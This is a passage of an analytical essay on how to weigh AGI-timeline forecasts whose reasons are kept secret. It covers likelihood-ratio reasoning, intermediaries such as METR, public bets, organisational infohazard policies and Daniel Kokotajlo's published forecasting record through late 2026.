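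Taylor's colleague in effect chose the first row. Taylor's argument about incentives supports a low ratio, because an organization that gains from short timelines might claim to have secret reasons whether or not AGI was near. A forecaster with a long record of being right and nothing to gain deserves a higher ratio. A listener can therefore reasonably believe undisclosed reasons to some extent, but has to judge the speaker instead of the argument.

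The difference between 67 and 33 percent matters more in practice, and secrecy makes it hard to resolve. Three forecasters may be relying on the same experiment, and a listener can't know this when all three withhold their reasons.

Secrecy also changes what people can learn from the absence of a good public argument. Vaniver gave the example of someone who writes that biological weapons are too hard to make to be worth worrying about. A person who knows better won't reply with instructions, so the mistake goes uncorrected. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that somebody would have published a convincing argument for AGI within ten years if it were coming that soon, and a 10 percent chance if it weren't. A listener who starts at 20 percent and finds no such argument should multiply the odds by 0.2/0.9, which lowers the estimate to about 5 percent. If people with good arguments tend to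 hide them, and this lowers the 80 percent chance to 30, the estimate should fall only to about 16 percent. Forecasters who keep their reasons secret therefore have some right to complain when others treat silence as proof that they have no reasons, but their secrecy doesn't justify raising the estimate above 20 percent.

### Ways to let people check something

The commenter who listed the four drawbacks of secrecy suggested a compromise in which a forecaster would publish a full probability distribution, say what percentage of the reasoning rests on private ideas about how AI works, and explain the rest. Readers could then check the public reasoning and later compare the distribution with what happened.

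A percentage of one's reasons is vague, though, and two probabilities would be clearer. Suppose a forecaster says that public evidence alone supports a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years, and that private reasons raise this to 60 percent. The odds have risen from 1/3 to 3/2, so the forecaster is giving the private reasons a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A reader who trusts the forecaster less can use a lower ratio, for example 1.5, and get 33 percent, but still can't check whether the private reasons are any good.

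Taylor proposed an intermediary to deal with that. Alice could tell her secret to Carol, whom Bob also trusts, and Carol could tell Bob how dangerous it is. Carol can check that the reasons exist, that they are more than a vague feeling, and that publishing them might do harm. If she sees several forecasters' reasons, she can also say whether they all have the same source, which would settle whether the three claims in the table justify 67 percent or 33 percent. She can't establish that the reasons are correct, since competent people disagree about AGI even when they have read the same arguments.

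Vaniver asked whether such people exist. Taylor thought nobody was trusted by everyone, but that two particular people could often find someone they both trusted. Selection is also a problem, because people who choose a subject often believed in it beforehand. In the thread on Clarke's 2022 post, the commenter Emrik noted that about 70 percent of philosophers of religion accept or lean toward theism, compared with 16 percent of all philosophers surveyed. Alice will tend to trust people who already worry about AGI, so Bob should prefer a Carol who started out skeptical.

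Readers can check dated forecasts themselves, without an intermediary. In December 2024, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) gave a median of 2027. In February 2026, Nikola moved it to the end of 2029, explaining that the predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish and had translated into smaller real-world effects than expected. Readers learned something about Nikola's accuracy well before 2027 because the forecast included nearer predictions. A forecaster with secret reasons can also publish nearer predictions, provided that they don't reveal the method.

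Bets add a penalty for being wrong. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, challenged a claim that there was more than a 30 percent chance of extremely dangerous AI within 3 to 7 years. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market page that reproduces some of the terms, they bet at even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by January 1, 2026. The list included a model scoring above 80 percent on every task in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a training run on hardware worth a billion dollars. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both at least two years before the deadline.

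The bet showed that Barnett's side had underestimated progress on the listed milestones. When someone said that Barnett should now accept the original claim about dangerous AI, he disagreed, partly because people use "AGI" for much weaker systems than he had in mind. The winners didn't have to explain why they had expected to win, so the bet tested their judgment without revealing their reasons.

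In *How can I bet on short timelines*, Kokotajlo gave about a 50 percent chance that a point of no return would come by 2030, and said money would be worth almost nothing to him afterward. A bet that pays him when AGI arrives is therefore useless to him. A skeptic could instead pay him $1,000 now, in return for $1,500 in 2030 if the world is still normal. At 50 percent, he expects to repay $750 on average, ignoring interest. A skeptic who puts the chance at 10 percent expects to receive $1,350, so both sides expect to gain.

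In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), Kokotajlo suggested paying someone with longer timelines now. If that person later moved substantially toward his view, they would publicly admit he was right and give him a platform. Alternatively, he would pay for a recorded two-hour conversation in which both sides gave their reasons. Only the conversation would present his arguments to someone who could criticize them.

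People have also bet on the economic effects of AI. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that real GDP per person would grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, they would break even on average if the chance were 20 percent. Observers can infer that they think the chance is higher, or at least that they were willing to risk $60,000, without knowing their reasons.

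## Who has withheld their reasons and who has published them

Jessica Taylor's 2021 account of MIRI is the most detailed description of people at an organization discouraging a colleague from talking about timelines. She wrote that people tried hard to convince her that AGI was coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even abstractly and without describing any new algorithm. MIRI also told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force a colleague to reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to go to an executive instead, who would connect people with similar projects. Taylor later published forecasting work much like the blog post she had been discouraged from writing, and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

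This is one former employee's memory of events about four years earlier. But in the comments, Vaniver wrote "I believe this" about the idea that such a conversation could bring AI sooner, and Habryka said he kind of believed it too. Neither concluded that people should keep quiet about timelines. Vaniver pointed out that the more dangerous it seems to share a belief, the more its holder needs to know whether it is true. For example, someone who thinks that X and Y together are enough for unsafe AGI might have five more years to prepare if that belief is wrong.

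In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy covered research, not forecasts, but a researcher whose timeline depended on an internal result could no longer explain that timeline to outsiders. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that this research had gone too slowly and that it was looking for other approaches. Outsiders can't tell whether the policy ever kept anything useful from AI companies, because they haven't seen most of the results.

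Conjecture, a London startup working on AI safety, published its infohazard policy in July 2022. The policy limited secret information to named individuals and private information to particular groups, while anyone could have public information. A coordinator kept track of who knew a secret and who else could hear it. This took some of the decision away from the person who had the idea, who might overrate it.

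The policy didn't stop people at Conjecture from arguing for short timelines. Two of them wrote *AGI in sight*, which listed obstacles that AI developers had overcome in the previous few years. It also said the authors could think of no remaining obstacle that would last more than six months once people worked on it. Readers could check the past successes, but they had much less information for judging the claim about the future.

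### An improvement nobody named

A LessWrong commenter called Mako wrote that many people were reacting to a significant improvement to language models that they could "see over the horizon". Mako said these people wouldn't discuss it publicly "for obvious reasons" and might not admit to it if asked. Another user replied that they hadn't been able to find anyone who seemed to mean such an improvement, and asked whether Mako had heard about it from somebody or worked at a company where people would know.

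Mako answered neither question, but said that basically everyone working professionally on AGI sees possible improvements they don't talk about. The three biggest labs required non-disclosure agreements even for job interviews, and their job advertisements showed that they were trying many things they hadn't announced.

This is probably true, but much weaker than the original claim. Mako started with one improvement that many people could foresee, and ended by observing that companies have unpublished ideas, which is also true of drug companies and carmakers. The non-disclosure agreements are evidence of trade secrecy rather than of caution about AGI. Language models have since improved enormously, but nobody can tell whether Mako was right, because Mako never described the improvement.

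### Promoting the overhang post

LessWrong's moderators faced the opposite decision in 2020, when Andy Jones published "Are we in an AI overhang?" An overhang exists when people have the resources to build a much more powerful AI but haven't because nobody has realized it would work. Jones worried that within months GPT-3 would prompt large companies to start projects a hundred times its size.

After a moderator featured the post, a reader asked what had convinced the moderator that it wasn't something like an infohazard. The moderator replied that open conversation about an overhang would help people coordinate. Many people in machine learning already held the view, so another article would change few minds, but a good summary could create common knowledge. The moderator added that the post emphasized safety more than its successor probably would, that featuring it mainly meant sending it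 to readers already concerned about safety, and that it had already been popular on Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

The last reason is sound, but it applies only to featuring a post that was already circulating, so it wouldn't have helped Jones decide whether to publish. The claim about machine learning researchers is less reassuring, because AI companies were the ones that could act on the post, and Habryka wrote a year later that the vast majority of them still weren't taking the scaling hypothesis seriously. Both statements could be true, since researchers don't control their employers' budgets. The post also made a new argument for a known but disputed idea, which is one of the two cases that Byrnes considered troublesome. The moderator's best argument was therefore that the benefits outweighed the risk.

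### Kokotajlo's record

Daniel Kokotajlo has published his reasons repeatedly since 2020. That August, a LessWrong thread invited people to draw their timelines, and a weighted mixture of the answers had a median of June 2047. Kokotajlo's own median was late 2034. He said his reasoning was basically similar to that of another contributor, Ethan Perez, who had described three steps to AGI. Perez gave a 3/4 chance that developers would build a language model with human-level language ability, a 2/3 chance that they could then add vision, and a 1/2 chance that they could then get the model to act in the world. Multiplying these gives a 1/4 chance of AGI from existing techniques, probably between 2024 and 2037. Perez thought AGI would otherwise need several breakthroughs, and spread the remaining probability over the century.

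Kokotajlo put the chance for existing techniques at 30 percent. He thought that if five more orders of magnitude of computation were enough, AGI would probably come within about five years. He posted a slide summarizing the model he gave the most weight. When someone offered to bet against him, he said he would be even happier to discuss models and evidence.

Publishing all this let people find the weak points. One contributor argued that a bigger language model couldn't make long-term plans, so AGI within five years would require a sudden jump. Kokotajlo replied that existing trends pointed to something like a GPT-5 in three years, a thousand times bigger than GPT-3 and human-level at almost all text-based tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, five years after that reply.

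In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo described speculative AI systems in much more detail. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The post imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016. GPT-3 took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, so a comparable project could now use 10^35. Kokotajlo asked what people could build with that much computation and the ideas of 2020, and gave five answers:

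- *OmegaStar* is a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, enlarged ten million times to the size of a human brain. Its developers train it on all 30,000 games in the Steam library, then on the whole internet, and then on conversations with billions of people.
- *Amp(GPT-7)* starts as a model trained on the world's text, audio and video. It learns to use a library of functions for searching the web, writing code and splitting tasks into parts. Many calls to the model then work together as a "bureaucracy" that makes plans and leaves notes for itself, and developers repeatedly copy the bureaucracies that perform best.
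- *Crystal Nights* evolves intelligent creatures in a simulated world.
- *Skunkworks* automatically designs and tests machines in simulation.
- *Neuromorph* searches through variations on a simulated human brain.

Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance that at least one of his five projects would produce transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) within five years, and 99 percent on his inside view alone. In Ajeya Cotra's timelines model, the chance that 10^35 operations would be enough for transformative AI was only about 50 percent. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who put that chance at 80 percent should have a median around 2040 instead of Cotra's 2050, and he asked people with longer timelines to explain why his five projects would fail.

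Nobody had the computers to build these systems as described. But Amp(GPT-7) looks a lot like the AI agents of 2026, which call tools, write code and divide work among copies of themselves. A forecaster who worried about giving companies ideas might have left it out. Kokotajlo probably didn't reveal much, since he linked to people who were already demonstrating simpler versions with GPT-3. There seems to be no evidence that anyone built agents because of the post.

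Later in 2021 he published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story about how AI might develop. His later co-authors credit it with anticipating several developments more than a year before ChatGPT, including the rise of chain of thought, training runs costing $100 million and US controls on AI chip exports.

In November 2023, while Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI, LessWrong published a dialogue between him, Cotra and Ege Erdil about when AI would be able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. All three answered the same question, so differing definitions of AGI can't explain the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI's confidential results explained some of that gap.

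The same difficulty affects a small part of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published with supporting research after Kokotajlo left OpenAI. They based it on trend extrapolations, simulated crises, expert feedback, earlier forecasts and "experience at OpenAI". Readers can examine most of this, but not the experience. The authors asked people to argue with the scenario and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

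Publishing so much caused problems that a private forecast would have avoided. Many readers took 2027 as a confident prediction, when it was only the year the authors thought most likely. They added a note to the top of the page in November 2025 to correct this. One LessWrong user asked whether they had chosen a frightening date for effect, and worried that it would look like crying wolf. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short.

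Two weeks after the scenario came out, he argued in "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical" that if a company built AGI in secret, too few people would be able to check whether it was safe, and a small group would have too much power. This argument is about companies' conduct, not the reasons behind a forecast.

He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, also check their own work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an AI that a company would value above all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In late November 2026, he told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do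 next*, that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027.

| When Kokotajlo gave the forecast | What he was forecasting | Date by which he gave about even odds |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | AGI | Late 2034 |
| 2021 | AGI | 2030 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its human programmers | Mid-2028 |
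| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2027 |

The last column covers different milestones, so it doesn't track one forecast. AI should be able to automate AI research before it can do every other kind of job.

Kokotajlo appears never to have said publicly that he withheld a particular insight of his own. When he remarked that people with short timelines are evasive because they fear infohazards, he was describing what others do.

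### What is left to withhold in late 2026

Forecasters can now argue for a short timeline mostly from public measurements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model originally extrapolated this figure to predict when AI would automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows what task length, if any, would be enough for AI to automate coding, and people disagree about how much the trend will speed up.

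They now prefer to use *uplift*, which is how many times as fast a company's programmers work with AI. They find how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles, then extrapolate. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that quantity is 0.5. It doubles to 1 when they work 2 times as fast, and to 2 when they work 3 times as fast.

Anthropic also publishes figures on its own research. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected near-full automation by the end of 2027. Rivals can learn from these figures that Anthropic's methods are working without learning what the methods are.

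The companies keep those methods and many of their results as trade secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speedup. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", a reason that fits both commercial interest and caution about AGI.

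METR did roughly the job Taylor had proposed for an intermediary. It could say whether a finding depended on redacted evidence, and it could disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speedup, which makes its conclusion more persuasive than the same conclusion from people who had predicted one. Still, METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

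Readers who couldn't see that evidence changed their forecasts anyway. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called METR's report the biggest reason they now expected an AI able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4 percent chance to the AI-driven speedup they inferred from the report.

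Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, changed his view much less. He pointed out that insiders had been saying for months that their secret information implied short timelines, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

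An independent forecaster has much less to withhold than these companies do. The companies can already read the public case for short timelines, and they know more about their own methods than anyone outside. That leaves only an original idea that the companies lack, and a forecaster with one would need some reason to think the companies' researchers hadn't already tried it.

People with short timelines have at least forecast AI progress better than most. In October 2026 Todd published "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", which scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that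 models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

These results count in favor of people who expected fast progress, including those who wouldn't say why. But Todd grouped forecasters by who they were, not by whether they had given their reasons, and scored predictions about things like benchmarks and revenue. A forecaster who extrapolated old scores and one who secretly relied on technique X could both have predicted 90 percent on FrontierMath. If companies reached that score with more computation and never used X, the second forecaster was right by luck, and no outsider would find out. Company leaders had a great deal of undisclosed information and predicted well, but they can see how unreleased models perform months before anyone else. That would help them predict next year's scores even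 if they were wrong about what it takes to build AGI.
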